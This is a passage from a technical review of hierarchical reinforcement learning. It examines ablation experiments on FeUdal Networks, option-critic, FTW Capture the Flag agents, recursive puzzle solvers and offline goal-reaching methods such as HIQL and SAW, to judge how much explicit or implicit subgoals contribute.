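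Vezhnevets and colleagues also compared FeUdal Networks with the LSTM agent in ten other games, trying discount factors of 0.95 and 0.99 for both. FeUdal Networks did better in five: Ms. Pacman, Amidar, Gravitar, Enduro and Frostbite, where it scored seven times as much as any other agent. The two were about equal in Hero and Space Invaders, and the LSTM agent did better in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that Seaquest and Breakout reward quick reactions more than long-term planning. Training the LSTM agent on 100-step sequences made it worse, so its short training window doesn't simply explain its losses.

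The mazes tested memory more directly. In one, the agent had to find a hidden platform in a pool and then return to it from random starting points. FeUdal Networks searched until it found the platform, and on later attempts searched only at the right distance from the centre. The LSTM agent always circled at about the same distance, apparently without using its memory. FeUdal Networks learned faster and earned more reward in all four mazes, but it also had its slow memory and a longer training window, so the result doesn't show how much the subgoals contributed.

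### What happens when the subgoals lose their meaning

An ablation by Vezhnevets and colleagues comes closer than any of these to isolating explicit subgoals. They kept the FeUdal architecture but removed the reward for following goals and trained the higher level's output using gradients from the lower level's policy, which left the hierarchy mostly implicit. This version performed much worse than the full system.

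This result is good evidence that the FeUdal design needs meaningful goals. It is weaker evidence against implicit hierarchy in general, because Vezhnevets and colleagues built the architecture around those goals. The stripped-down version had nothing to replace the meaningful goals it lost, whereas an agent designed without subgoals, such as the Capture the Flag agent, has other training terms that shape what its slow layer stores.

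The other tests show which features of the goals matter:

| Change to FeUdal Networks | Result |
|---|---|
| Goals are places instead of directions | Much worse |
| Higher level learns goals by a standard policy gradient | Much worse |
| Lower level receives only the goal reward | Worse, but better than the two changes above |
| Higher level looks one step ahead instead of ten | Worse, but less so than the other changes |

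The last result resembles what Nachum and colleagues found with HIRO, where agents that changed goals at every step could still make progress. In both systems, having a goal at all seems to matter more than how long it lasts. High weights on the goal reward went with high scores in Gravitar and Amidar, while lower weights worked better in some other games.

FeUdal Networks also did well in a test of transfer. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action four times. Vezhnevets and colleagues removed this repetition from trained agents and let them continue learning. Transferred FeUdal agents learned better than new ones in every game tested, while transferred LSTM agents did so only in Ms. Pacman. This supports the idea that the higher level had learned something that did not depend on the details of the actions. But the test did not show zero-shot generalisation, because the agents kept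 learning after the change. The researchers had also lengthened the FeUdal agent's goal horizon and memory intervals fourfold to match the new speed.

By contrast, a version of FeUdal Networks scored zero on the ant corridor, obstacle and chasm tasks. Nachum and colleagues had rebuilt its main ideas on top of HIRO because the original code was unavailable, and they left out its slow memory because the tasks did not need it. Replacing HIRO's goals with learned ones was enough to reduce HIRO's success rate to zero on all three tasks. HIRO is given the ant's position, which is an ideal goal, whereas the Atari screen has nothing comparable. The two sets of results therefore don't show which design is better in general.

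### Option-critic without lasting options

Bacon and colleagues compared option-critic with two flat agents in a four-room test. Option-critic learned the first goal about as fast as the flat agents, but learned faster than they did after the goal moved. Its options tended to end near the doorways, which people also tend to pick as subgoals. On Atari, it beat DQN in three of four games. In Asterix, one of the four games, FeUdal Networks later scored more than 20 times option-critic's published result, but Vezhnevets and colleagues also built on a stronger learning method.

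The four-room results seemed to show that options help because they let an agent commit to useful behaviour for several steps. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) tested this explanation by training agents with one, two, four and eight options. They ran 350 agents per setting, froze them after 1,000 episodes, and calculated exactly how many steps each would need on average to reach the goal, with a limit of 1,000 steps. Some agents received the original reward of 1 at the goal, and others lost 1 point for every step.

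They then forced every option to end after a single step, which removes all temporal abstraction. With a penalty for each step, increasing the number of options from one to eight cut the expected journey from 962 steps to 117 for ordinary option-critic, and from 963 to 122 for the one-step version. These are averages over five versions of the grid with different amounts of random movement. The differences between the two agents were within the margin of error for every number of options, so the gain cannot have come from options lasting more than one step.

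With the original reward, the effect of learned termination on the number of steps taken during training depended on the number of options. With two options, agents that learned when to stop needed 12% to 24% fewer steps than agents that always stopped, but with eight they needed 11% to 37% more. The result with eight options is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that agents did worse when they chose again at every step from the start of training. Whether committing to an option helps during training probably depends on the agent and the task.

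### Why the termination rule cannot be relied on

Liu and Jing also prove that option-critic's termination rule is an unreliable source of gains. Training pushes the rule towards continuing an option only if that is worth more than ending it and choosing again. If the agent uses the same value estimates to pick options and to decide when to end them, no option can meet that condition, so every option ends after one step.

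In option-critic, the policy over options sometimes explores by picking an option that doesn't have the highest estimated value. The termination rule can prevent this exploration because it compares estimated values without any allowance for exploring. Suppose a good option gives a reward of 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, while a bad one always gives 0.5. With a probability of 1 in 16, the good option gives no reward on its first two tries. Its estimated value is then zero, and the agent is running the bad option. Whenever the policy over options would try the good option again, the termination rule keeps the bad one running because its estimated value is higher. The agent therefore never collects the experience that would correct its estimate of the good option.

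In this example, expected regret grows linearly with the number of steps under the learned rule, but only logarithmically with one-step options. After a million steps, it is at least 15,600 points with the learned rule and at most about 890 with one-step options. This is a worst case, and Liu and Jing also give an example in which the rule helps because the agent is already running the best option. The proof is consistent with Sutton and colleagues' result that ending an option early can only help, because that result assumes the agent already knows the true values.

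### Extra options as spare copies

Liu and Jing attribute the gain from having more options to a setting in the original four-room experiment rather than to lasting options. Each option chooses actions using a "temperature", which controls how strongly it favours actions that seem better. Bacon and colleagues set it to 0.001. Combined with the learning rate, this multiplies every estimated advantage by 250. If an action first looks better than average by 0.032, its probability jumps from 25% to more than 99.9%. The option then almost never tries anything else in that state, and the update for the chosen action shrinks to almost nothing, so the option stays stuck even if the action is wrong. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis.

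To test the explanation, they trained agents normally for 500 episodes and then copied them. One copy continued as before, and the other took a random action 10% of the time. They switched off these random actions before measuring performance, so any improvement had to come from what the agent had learned. With the original reward, the expected steps to the goal were:

| Number of options | Without added exploration | With added exploration |
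|---|---|---|
| 1 | 307 | 55 |
| 2 | 153 | 67 |
| 4 | 79 | 69 |
| 8 | 56 | 60 |

Exploration helped all 350 of the single-option agents, and agents with one option and exploration did about as well as agents with eight options and no exploration. Once the agents explored properly, extra options made them slightly worse. An agent with one option is effectively flat, so the apparent benefit of more options came from compensating for poor exploration, which a flat agent could avoid.

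The extra options served as backups for one another. In a version of the grid where the agent is penalized for each step and half its moves send it to a random cell, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. But because the options were stuck in different states, the share of states in which every option was stuck fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. It would have been about 1.5% if the options had gotten stuck independently. With eight options, the agent's main problem was choosing among them, since in 43% of states it picked a stuck option when a working one was available.

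This also casts doubt on the original comparison with flat agents. Bacon and colleagues' flat agents had the same temperature of 0.001, so they may well have had the same fault, with no spare copies to mask it. Liu and Jing did not repeat the test in which the goal moves, but spare copies could also explain the faster recovery, since an agent whose actions have become fixed for the old goal would benefit from alternatives.

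The problem also occurs beyond small grids and very low temperatures. Liu and Jing found it in neural versions of the agent, including one with a temperature of 0.5. With one option, these agents took nearly the full 1,000 steps. Adding a training term that rewards varied actions cut this to about 207 steps in one environment and 156 in another, and with that term, every increase in the number of options made performance worse. Bacon and colleagues had noticed options becoming too rigid in their Atari experiments and added a similar term, so those results are less open to this criticism.

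### A problem with the algorithms or with the idea?

Defenders of hierarchy can reply that these experiments expose faults only in particular algorithms, and Klissarov and colleagues argue along these lines. They treat the harm that Jong and colleagues found as a sign that the options suited the task badly. They also list better exploration as one of the main benefits of hierarchy, so finding that HIRO's advantage comes from exploration does not count against hierarchy. And they expect hierarchy to help mainly when an agent can reuse its skills across many tasks or build them from existing data, whereas most of these experiments trained agents from scratch on a single task.

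The reply is convincing about reuse, because none of the experiments tested zero-shot generalisation and so they cannot show that explicit subgoals fail to provide it. It is less convincing about single tasks, because much of the evidence that hierarchy speeds up learning came from the same algorithms. If option-critic's gains came from spare copies and HIRO's from exploration that simpler agents can match, those gains are no longer evidence for learned options or a learned choice of subgoals. The best remaining evidence of this kind is the test that removed the meaningful goals from FeUdal Networks, and it covers only one architecture.

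Several later methods avoid at least part of the criticism. Liu and Jing's proofs apply only to termination rules trained solely on the return, so they do not cover Harb and colleagues' deliberation cost or the termination critic, a 2019 method that favours options with predictable outcomes. Liu and Jing regard both as stopgaps and leave open whether either can be shown to help. HIRO and Director avoid the problem altogether because they change goals at fixed intervals.

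Better exploration could still explain the advantage of a hierarchical method that avoids the termination problem. This explanation applies directly to HIRO, and it could also account for any advantage that Director has over DreamerV2, which lacks Director's exploration bonus. It cannot explain a difference between a hierarchical agent and a flat one if both learn from the same fixed set of recorded experience and neither gathers more. Offline goal-reaching benchmarks are therefore a cleaner test of what subgoals add.

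## Experiments that remove the slow layer from recurrent agents

Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO's parts separately and traced most of its advantage to exploration. Recurrent agents with a slow layer need to be tested the same way, because their designers usually add the slow layer together with new training losses, and sometimes with extra memory. An experiment that removes "the hierarchy" can therefore remove those additions too.

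### The Capture the Flag tournament

Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 FTW agents together for about 450,000 games each, always in teams of two. They tested the agents on new maps, some larger than any indoor training map, and in teams of one to four. Forty people with first-person gaming experience also took part, in randomly mixed teams of people and agents.

A pair of FTW agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than a pair of people. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent teammate, and even then their estimated chance of winning was 5%. The agents had trained only with one another, so they were generalising zero-shot to new partners as well as new maps.

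Quick reactions explain only part of the result. Players tag opponents by shooting them, which sends them back to base. The agents hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48% for people, but they still won more often than people after the researchers lowered their accuracy to a human level. In a later study, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents that saw the game 267 milliseconds late, and strong human players won 21% of games against them.

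Two professional games testers, playing as a team, learned to beat a fixed pair of agents consistently after six hours of practice on one complicated map that the agents had never seen. They did this by learning the agents' preferred routes, drawing maps and coordinating their attacks to avoid those routes. When every game had a new map, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. The agents' skill therefore carried over to new maps, but they were still vulnerable to opponents who had time to study them on a single map.

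These results describe the whole system and do not show what the slow core contributed. The best evidence on that comes from a test called fetch, in which two copies of the same agent collect flags with no opponents. Agents trained on the full game played fetch without further training, on indoor maps they had not seen. Each score is an average over 10,000 matches:

| Agent | Trained with | Reward | Recurrent memory | Flags per match |
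|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself | Standard game points | LSTM | 9 |
| Population | Other agents | Standard game points | LSTM | 14 |
| FTW without temporal hierarchy | Other agents | Learned from game points | LSTM | 23 |
| Full FTW | Other agents | Learned from game points | Fast and slow cores | 37 |

Scripted bots scored 14. Each row of the table improves on the one above by a factor of about 1.6, so the two-speed memory mattered about as much as training with a population or learning the reward.

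Jaderberg and colleagues also trained both FTW versions on fetch itself. The full agent then scored 44 flags and the version without temporal hierarchy scored 30. Without training on fetch, each version scored seven flags fewer, a loss of 16% for the full agent and 23% for the other, so the gap was 14 flags in both cases. The full agent was clearly better at fetch, but most of its advantage was already there when both agents trained on the task, so little of it came from better transfer. The scores come without any measure of variation between training runs.

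### What the agents did and what they stored

In fetch, the full agent learned a way of coordinating with its partner in the maze that the ablated versions did not. For the full game, Jaderberg and colleagues cut play into two-second clips and sorted them automatically into 32 types of behaviour. One type, waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear, occurred only in FTW agents with the slow core.

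Waiting pays off only later, so a longer memory might support it. But a stronger agent probably also reaches the opponents' base more often and has more chances to learn the tactic. The observation is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the slow core encoded a plan to wait.

The researchers also used linear probes to test for 200 facts about the game. These came from asking 40 questions, such as whether the agent has the flag, about five moments in the past, present and future. FTW's internal state was especially informative about the past. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91% on FTW and 70% on an agent trained by self-play, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

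That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the slow core, because the self-play agent also lacked the population and the learned reward. The probes also read the fast and slow cores together, so the information they found could have been stored in either. Showing what the slow core stores would require probing each core separately and comparing the full agent with the version that differs only in its memory.

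### What the ablation removed

In their detailed list of experiments, Jaderberg and colleagues describe "FTW without temporal hierarchy" as the population-trained agent with a learned reward, and their diagrams show that this agent uses an ordinary LSTM. One part of their supplement instead describes it as the name suggests, with only the slow core missing.

The ablation therefore removed more than the slow clock. It must also have removed the latent variable between the memory and the actions, and the penalty for departing from the slow core's forecast, since there is no forecast without that core. It probably removed the external memory as well, because Jaderberg and colleagues describe it as an addition to the agent with two cores. Population-based training also had four fewer settings to tune, including the tick interval and the weight of the penalty.

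The external memory could matter a lot in fetch. By the end of training, the full agent mostly recalled memories formed near the entrances to the two bases, which would help it find its way back with a flag. Jaderberg and colleagues suggest that the temporal hierarchy and the external memory both help on new maps. The difference between 37 and 23 flags is good evidence that the full architecture helps, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having two timescales.

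They also tried more than two layers, but this made little difference. If adding ever slower layers were valuable in itself, we might expect a third to help, although a five-minute game may not need one.

The tournament included no agent with options or subgoals, so even a clean ablation of FTW would compare only two kinds of implicit hierarchy, one with a slow core and one without.

### Separating the slow core from its training loss

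Stooke, Jaderberg and colleagues came closer to separating these effects with the PPR agent. They used FTW's training method in Capture the Flag, including the population and the learned rewards, and changed only the recurrent network. All their agents used LSTM cores, so external memory was not a factor.

A flat LSTM agent won 50% of games against scripted bots of the second-highest skill level. An agent with PPR's slow core and separate fast branches, but without its added losses, won 62%. When Stooke and colleagues added the losses, which train the branches to produce similar policies, the win rate rose to nearly 90%.

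Stooke and colleagues did not test in Capture the Flag whether the losses would help without the slow core. They ran a similar experiment in a maze, where they trained a flat LSTM agent to predict its own policy up to ten steps ahead without seeing new images. This never improved the agent's performance.

| | Without added losses | With added losses |
|---|---|---|
| Flat LSTM | 50% | Not tested here; a related loss gave no gain in a maze |
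| Slow core and fast branches | 62% | Nearly 90% |

The structure and the losses therefore seem to depend on each other. A slow core makes it easier to keep information, and PPR's losses train it to keep what helps predict the agent's actions. A flat agent has no separate long-term store for those losses to shape. The evidence for this is incomplete, because the flat agent faced a different task and its predictions covered at most ten steps, while the slow core usually updated every 16 steps.

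FeUdal Networks also did much worse without the training that made their goals meaningful. Both designs needed a suitable objective as well as a slower level to get most of the benefit.

The maze experiment also showed that a flat agent can learn useful short sequences of different actions, even though nothing in its design groups actions together. An agent that followed its own predictions for seven steps without new images scored above 300, compared with about 340 when it used every image. Agents trained to repeat each action for about as long scored 50.

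### Which tasks benefit from a slow core

If a slow core mainly helps memory, it should help most on tasks that need memory. Stooke and colleagues compared PPR with a flat LSTM agent on 12 individual tasks in DeepMind Lab, the first-person environment also used for Capture the Flag. PPR did as well as or better than the LSTM agent on all of them.

In one task, the agent sees an object and must later choose a different one. PPR scored 65 and the flat agent 35, and only PPR showed that it had remembered the object. In another task, the agent must find an invisible platform and return to it from random starting points. This task is much like the hidden-platform maze in which FeUdal Networks beat an LSTM. PPR started to use its memory of the platform's location after about half as much experience as the flat agent. In a maze with a visible goal, PPR passed the flat agent's final score with less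 than half the experience.

The two agents scored about the same in a laser tag task that depends on quick reactions. This task is a useful control because a general improvement in learning would probably have raised the laser tag score too, whereas an improvement in long-term memory would not.

Stooke and colleagues then trained single agents on all 30 tasks in the DMLab-30 collection at once. PPR averaged 72.0% of human performance over eight runs, with each task's score capped, compared with 64.3% for the flat agent. The difference is modest, partly because the collection includes many tasks that need little long-term memory. They also found that doubling the size of a flat agent's LSTM had no effect, so PPR's larger number of recurrent weights is unlikely to explain its higher score.

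In tests on the invisible-platform task, the tick interval ranged from 2 to 32 steps. A wide range worked, but intervals of 16 or more worked best. In Capture the Flag, intervals of 8 and 16 gave similar results. Removing the prediction branch, which only shapes the memory during training, hurt performance badly on the platform task.

The DMLab-30 result measures learning on the training tasks, so it provides little evidence about generalisation to new tasks. It also includes no comparison with an explicit hierarchy. The PPR experiments do show that an implicit design can improve on a flat LSTM in the tasks where a slow core should help, provided that its training objective uses the slow core.

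### Relearning with familiar subgoals

Han and colleagues tested whether an implicit hierarchy can help an agent reuse what it has learned. Their robot first learned to visit a red, a green and a blue target in that order over 12,000 episodes. They then changed the order to green, blue, red for 3,000 episodes, and to blue, green, red for another 3,000. The network kept its learned weights at each change and continued to train.

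Han and colleagues compared their two-speed network with a single-layer LSTM of about the same size. The LSTM did very well on the first order but fell behind on the second and third. When they chose the learning settings at random, the LSTM was better than the two-speed network on the first order and still worse on the later ones, so an experiment that stopped after the first order could have favoured the LSTM.

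Han and colleagues attribute the difference to what each layer has to represent. In the LSTM, the same layer has to represent both the order of the targets and the movements needed to reach them, so changing one can disturb the other. In the two-speed network, the slow layer can learn a new order while the fast layer keeps its movement skills.

Several experiments support this explanation. In one, Han and colleagues froze the fast layer's weights before the third order, and the agent still learned it well by changing the rest of the network. They also measured how similar each network's activity was from one episode to the next, after aligning the moments when the robot reached its targets. Similarity stayed at about 0.95 in the slow layer through all three orders, but fell from 0.85 to 0.78 and then 0.54 in the LSTM.

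The most direct test fixed the slow layer's state at the average value it had halfway through the approach to one of the targets. The robot then consistently pursued that target, wherever it started. Fixing the fast layer's state only made the robot repeat one noisy action. The slow state therefore acted much like a subgoal variable, although nobody had designated it as one.

The LSTM and the two-speed network differ in more than the number of speeds. For example, the two-speed network has random noise in its units, and a version without noise did worse on all three orders. Tests within the two-speed design show the effect of the speeds more clearly: having two layers was not enough, and the upper one had to be slower. Swapping the time constants, so that the upper layer was faster than the lower one, made performance much worse. Giving both layers medium time constants and medium discount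 factors also hurt performance.

The task also helped the network find its subgoals. The robot received a reward of up to 0.8 at the first target, 2 at the second and 5 at the third, and it could observe each reward as it arrived. No one programmed a list of subgoals into the network, but the rewards marked the end of each one. The same structure might have been much harder to learn with a single reward at the end.

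Of these experiments, the one that puts familiar subgoals in new orders comes closest to testing compositional generalisation. But the agents had 3,000 episodes to adapt to each order, so it measures relearning. It compares an implicit hierarchy with a flat recurrent agent, and an agent with three explicit target-reaching skills might have adapted faster than either.

### Slow states in puzzle solvers

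A much larger set of ablations comes from puzzle-solving networks, which are trained on puzzles with known solutions rather than by reinforcement learning. These networks receive the whole puzzle at once and take no actions over time, so the experiments test whether a slow state helps a network refine an answer, not whether it helps an agent remember the past.

HRM, the puzzle solver with a fast and a slow module, attracted attention because it did well with only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples. One of its tests was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule for transforming coloured grids. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* attributes abstract planning to the slow module and detailed computation to the fast one.

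ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* casts doubt on that explanation. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left the rest of the system unchanged. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning, even though HRM used more computation.

The outer loop, which feeds HRM's result back in for further refinement, mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. When run for a single pass, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with only one.

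Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) then replaced HRM's two modules with one small network. According to ARC Prize, it has about 7 million parameters and scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Its loop also seems to matter mainly during training, since *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports an accuracy of 38.25% after the first step and 40.5% at the end.

TRM still keeps two states, a fast one for working and a slower one for the answer. The evidence on whether it needs both looked contradictory. On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 71.9% with a single state. But *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) found that a recurrent transformer with one state solved slightly more of these puzzles than HRM. Non-recurrent networks did much worse than either, which suggests that recurrence matters more than the division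 into two modules.

Rodrigues and Kang also interfered with HRM's two states while it worked. In Sudoku, freezing the slow state after the first step lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the fast state had almost no effect. In mazes, however, replacing the fast state with one from another maze cut the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points from the fourth step on, while replacing the slow state did little until the final step. The slow state therefore does not always hold the developing solution, even though it was intended to act as a planner.

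Their results also suggest caution about the probes of FTW, because a probe can read a fact from a network that doesn't rely on it in that form. Linear probes read facts about the puzzle from HRM's states with about 90% accuracy, but removing the directions that the probes used did no more damage than removing random ones.

### Slow change without a separate slow module

*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. It keeps TRM's network but gives it a single state whose numbers change at different speeds. At each step, every number moves some fraction of the way towards its new value, as in Yamashita and Tani's robot network. This fraction ranges from 1/49 for the slowest numbers to 1 for the fastest. The network can use all the numbers in its computation, but its answer must come from the slower half.

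On the hard Sudoku puzzles, this version solved 91.2% at the end of training. TRM reached 88.3% at its best but had dropped to 77.3% by the end. Glass and colleagues then removed the parts of their design one at a time:

| Version | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Many speeds, answer from the slower half | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Many speeds, answer from the whole state | 97.1% | 86.9% |
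| One slow speed for the whole state | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| No slow change at all | 99.3% | 55.0% |

Making the whole state change slowly at a single speed recovered 27 of the 36 points lost without slow change. Using a range of speeds recovered the other nine. A slow state helped, but it did not need its own module, and most of the benefit did not require more than one speed.

The version without slow change did best on the training puzzles and by far the worst on new ones. Slow change therefore seems to help by reducing overfitting, a serious problem with only 1,000 original training puzzles. The benefit also depends on the task, since the new design and TRM reached about the same best accuracy in a test on large mazes (94.2% and 94.5%).

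Glass and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison in which Shakhvalieva and colleagues found the hierarchy unnecessary and identified the stability of the recurrent state as the main bottleneck. They also report that Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, got about the same performance from HRM's fast module alone. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, added a state of intermediate speed to three of these networks and found no consistent gain. But all of their networks solved almost none of the puzzles because they had far less computing power than the original developers, so the experiment leaves the question open.

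It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents. FTW trained on a new indoor map in every game, so it had much less opportunity to overfit than a network trained on 1,000 puzzles. Slow change might be more useful for an agent that trains on a small, fixed set of levels. One way to test this would be to remove the slow module from HRM-Agent, the version of HRM that Dang and Rawlinson trained by reinforcement learning.

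## Tests on longer tasks and new combinations of subgoals

The robot in Han and colleagues' study and the option-critic agents both kept learning after their tasks changed. A stricter test is to freeze the agent and give it tasks that are longer than its training tasks or that combine familiar subgoals in new ways. Klissarov and colleagues name two properties that should help a hierarchy in such a test. Modularity means an agent can reuse the solution to a subtask without regard to how it works, and compositionality means it can combine such solutions to solve many larger tasks.

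### From four instructions to twenty

*Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) trains agents on lists of up to four instructions and tests them on lists of 20. The agents act in a 3D Minecraft world with a new layout in every episode and follow instructions such as "visit sheep" or "pick up 3 pig". The agent sees the whole list but gets no signal from the environment when it completes an instruction. It loses 0.1 points per step and gains 1 point only after completing the full list in order. Boxes worth a 0.9-point bonus also appear at random, so interrupting an instruction to collect one sometimes increases the total reward.

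The lower level is a single network that receives a subtask, such as "pick up, pig", and outputs both an action and the probability that the subtask is finished. It was trained on only some combinations of verb and object. To prepare it for the others, Oh and colleagues added a loss based on analogies, which trained the network to represent the difference between "visit pig" and "pick up pig" in the same way as the difference between "visit sheep" and "pick up sheep". This raised success on unseen combinations from 34.8% to 99.5%, while success on trained combinations was 99.8% with or without it. The network could therefore carry out new subtasks because of the analogies, which the researchers specified, and not because of the hierarchy alone.

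They then froze the lower level and trained a higher level to choose subtasks. The higher level has an LSTM and a pointer to the current instruction, which it can move one place forward or back. At every step, a learned gate controls whether the LSTM, the pointer and the subtask all update or all stay unchanged.

In Minecraft, this agent completed 95% of its training lists, 75% of 20-instruction lists made of familiar instructions, and 56% of those that included unseen ones. A flat LSTM agent completed only 1% of the training lists, so its score of zero on longer lists reveals nothing about generalisation. A simpler grid world gives a more useful comparison because the flat agent learned the short lists there fairly well. These scores average the best ten of 20 runs:

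| Agent | 4 instructions (training) | 20 familiar instructions | Expected at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat LSTM | 76.0% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Subtasks, chosen at every step | 81.0% | 28.0% | 35% |
| Subtasks, with the learned gate | 95.5% | 81.3% | 79% |

The last column is the training score raised to the fifth power, which is the expected score on a list five times as long if the agent makes mistakes at the same rate per instruction. Both agents with subtasks score close to this, but the flat agent scores far below it. It had learned to pick up or transform every matching object even when the instruction did not say "all". This does little harm in a list of four instructions, but in a list of 20 it destroys objects the agent needs for later instructions.

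The flat agent had the same kinds of layers as the higher level, including the LSTM, and had also practised the training subtasks beforehand. But it lacked the frozen skill and the signal that a subtask is finished. Oh and colleagues trained that signal directly on whether each subtask was complete, and they say the flat agent had difficulty detecting completion on its own. The hierarchical agents therefore had extra information as well as an extra level. Giving a flat LSTM the same signal as an input would have shown how much each contributed.

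The gate raised success on long lists by 53 points, compared with 28 points for adding subtasks to a flat agent. The gated agent also did better than one that could switch only when a subtask was finished. That agent completed 31% of the training lists in Minecraft and none of the long ones, because it kept searching for boxes that had not appeared and could not abandon the search. The gate leaves the LSTM unchanged for many steps at a time, much like the slow layers in Chung and colleagues' network, so the best agent in this experiment combined explicit subtasks with a slow recurrent memory.

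### Joining pieces of recorded journeys

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for agents that learn offline, meaning from a fixed set of recordings rather than their own experience. The recordings contain no rewards, and the agent must learn from them to reach any given goal state in as few steps as possible. In the "stitch" version of the benchmark's mazes, each recording covers at most four cells, while the test journeys require the agent to join up to eight recordings. The maze stays the same, so only the combinations of journeys are new.

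The benchmark includes one method with explicit subgoals, HIQL, which dates from 2023. HIQL learns a value function that estimates how quickly the agent can get from each state to each goal. It then trains two policies from that function, a higher level that picks a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead and a lower level that picks the actions. The flat method GCIVL learns its value function in the same way but trains only one policy, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the subgoals. All the methods used the same recordings and had a similar amount of tuning, and each maze score averages eight runs over five goals:

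| Stitch task | GCIVL (flat) | Best flat method | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 44% | 59% | 94% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 18% | 18% | 67% |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze | 12% | 36% | 88% |
| Moving point, medium maze | 70% | 80% | 74% |
| Moving point, large maze | 12% | 84% | 13% |

HIQL has a large lead when the agent has to control a robot's joints, but not when it only has to move a point. The best flat method in the point mazes is QRL, whose value function is constrained to behave like a distance, so going from A to C can never take longer than going through B. Connecting journeys seems to depend mainly on the value function, since HIQL did about as well as GCIVL when moving was easy. Subgoals seem to help the agent use that knowledge to choose good movements. In the giant maze, however, HIQL succeeded only 2% of the time with the four-legged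 robot and 3% with the humanoid.

HIQL does not outperform flat methods on every task. When the agent had to move a single cube with a robot arm and received exact positions, HIQL succeeded in 15% of attempts and the best flat method in 68%. When the agent received images instead, HIQL succeeded in 89% and the best flat method in 60%. Park and colleagues say that the two kinds of input generally carry the same information, so the design that generalises better can depend on how the agent observes the task.

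### Subgoals that only the training uses

The earlier explanation for HIRO's success, better exploration, cannot apply to HIQL. Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, looked for other reasons. One is that discounted values differ little between actions when the goal is far away. With γ = 0.99, one step towards a goal 500 steps away changes the value about 118 times less than one step towards a goal 25 steps away, so small errors in the estimate can hide the difference. A nearby subgoal makes actions easier to compare.

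To test this explanation, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy, scoring its actions by progress towards a subgoal. When trained on long recordings, it succeeded in 55% of attempts in the large maze with the four-legged robot, compared with 16% for GCIVL and 90% for a version of HIQL. The clearer scores therefore closed about half the gap between GCIVL and HIQL. Zhou and Kao attribute much of the remaining gap to the data. A recorded action is usually a good way to reach the states that came soon after it, but rarely a good way to reach a distant goal. HIQL trains its lower level only to reach those nearby states.

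Their method, SAW, uses both benefits to train a flat policy. It first trains a helper policy to reach nearby subgoals. It then trains the flat policy, which receives only the final goal $g$, to choose the same actions as the helper does when the helper receives a subgoal $w$ from the same recording. Each example has the weight

$$e^{\beta\,[V(w,g) - V(s,g)]}$$

where $V(s,g)$ is the value of state $s$ for goal $g$ and β controls how strongly the weight favours good subgoals. With β = 1, a subgoal that raises the value by 2 counts about 55 times as much as one that lowers it by 2. A second training term learns directly from the value function. At test time the helper is gone, and the agent neither chooses nor stores a subgoal.

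| Task, with long recordings | GCIVL (flat) | HIQL (subgoals) | SAW (flat at test time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 16% | 91% | 90% |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid robot, large maze | 2% | 49% | 46% |
| Humanoid robot, giant maze | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Robot arm with a drawer, window and buttons | 42% | 38% | 63% |

Zhou and Kao took the scores for GCIVL and HIQL from the benchmark and tuned SAW themselves. Tuning can matter, since SAW reached 32% on the single-cube task with one value-learning setting and 72% with another. Even so, the maze results suggest that an agent doesn't need explicit subgoals while it acts. A flat policy can match HIQL if subgoals shape its training. Similarly, the flat agent that learned from HIRO's experience did nearly as well as HIRO. These mazes used long recordings, so they did not test whether SAW can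 join short ones.

### A billion steps of data

A flat method might also catch up with more data. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested this with up to a billion recorded steps per task, about a thousand times the usual amount. Their four tasks were moving eight cubes, solving two button puzzles and steering a humanoid through the giant maze. They gave the agents exact positions and removed some goals that might require generalising beyond the data, so the experiments tested how agents handle long tasks more than how they handle new ones.

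None of the four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, and all of them failed completely with eight cubes. A flat network with 591 million parameters, about 35 times the standard size, did not master the tasks either. The same methods generally did well with two cubes or a smaller puzzle, which suggests that the recordings were good enough and the length of the tasks caused the failures.

Longer tasks make both values and actions harder to learn, for different reasons. A standard method updates each value estimate from the estimate one step later, so errors can build up over many steps. Park and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated combination lock in which each correct action moves the agent one position forward and a wrong one sends it back to the start. With 4,096 positions, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 one-step updates, but only 64 updates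 if each covers 64 steps. The one-step method had much larger errors in its values, even though the errors in its individual updates were similar.

Some of the advantage of hierarchical methods may come from multi-step updates, which flat agents can also use. When the researchers gave a flat agent these updates and kept the network size and the rest of the training objective the same, it improved substantially on many of the tasks.

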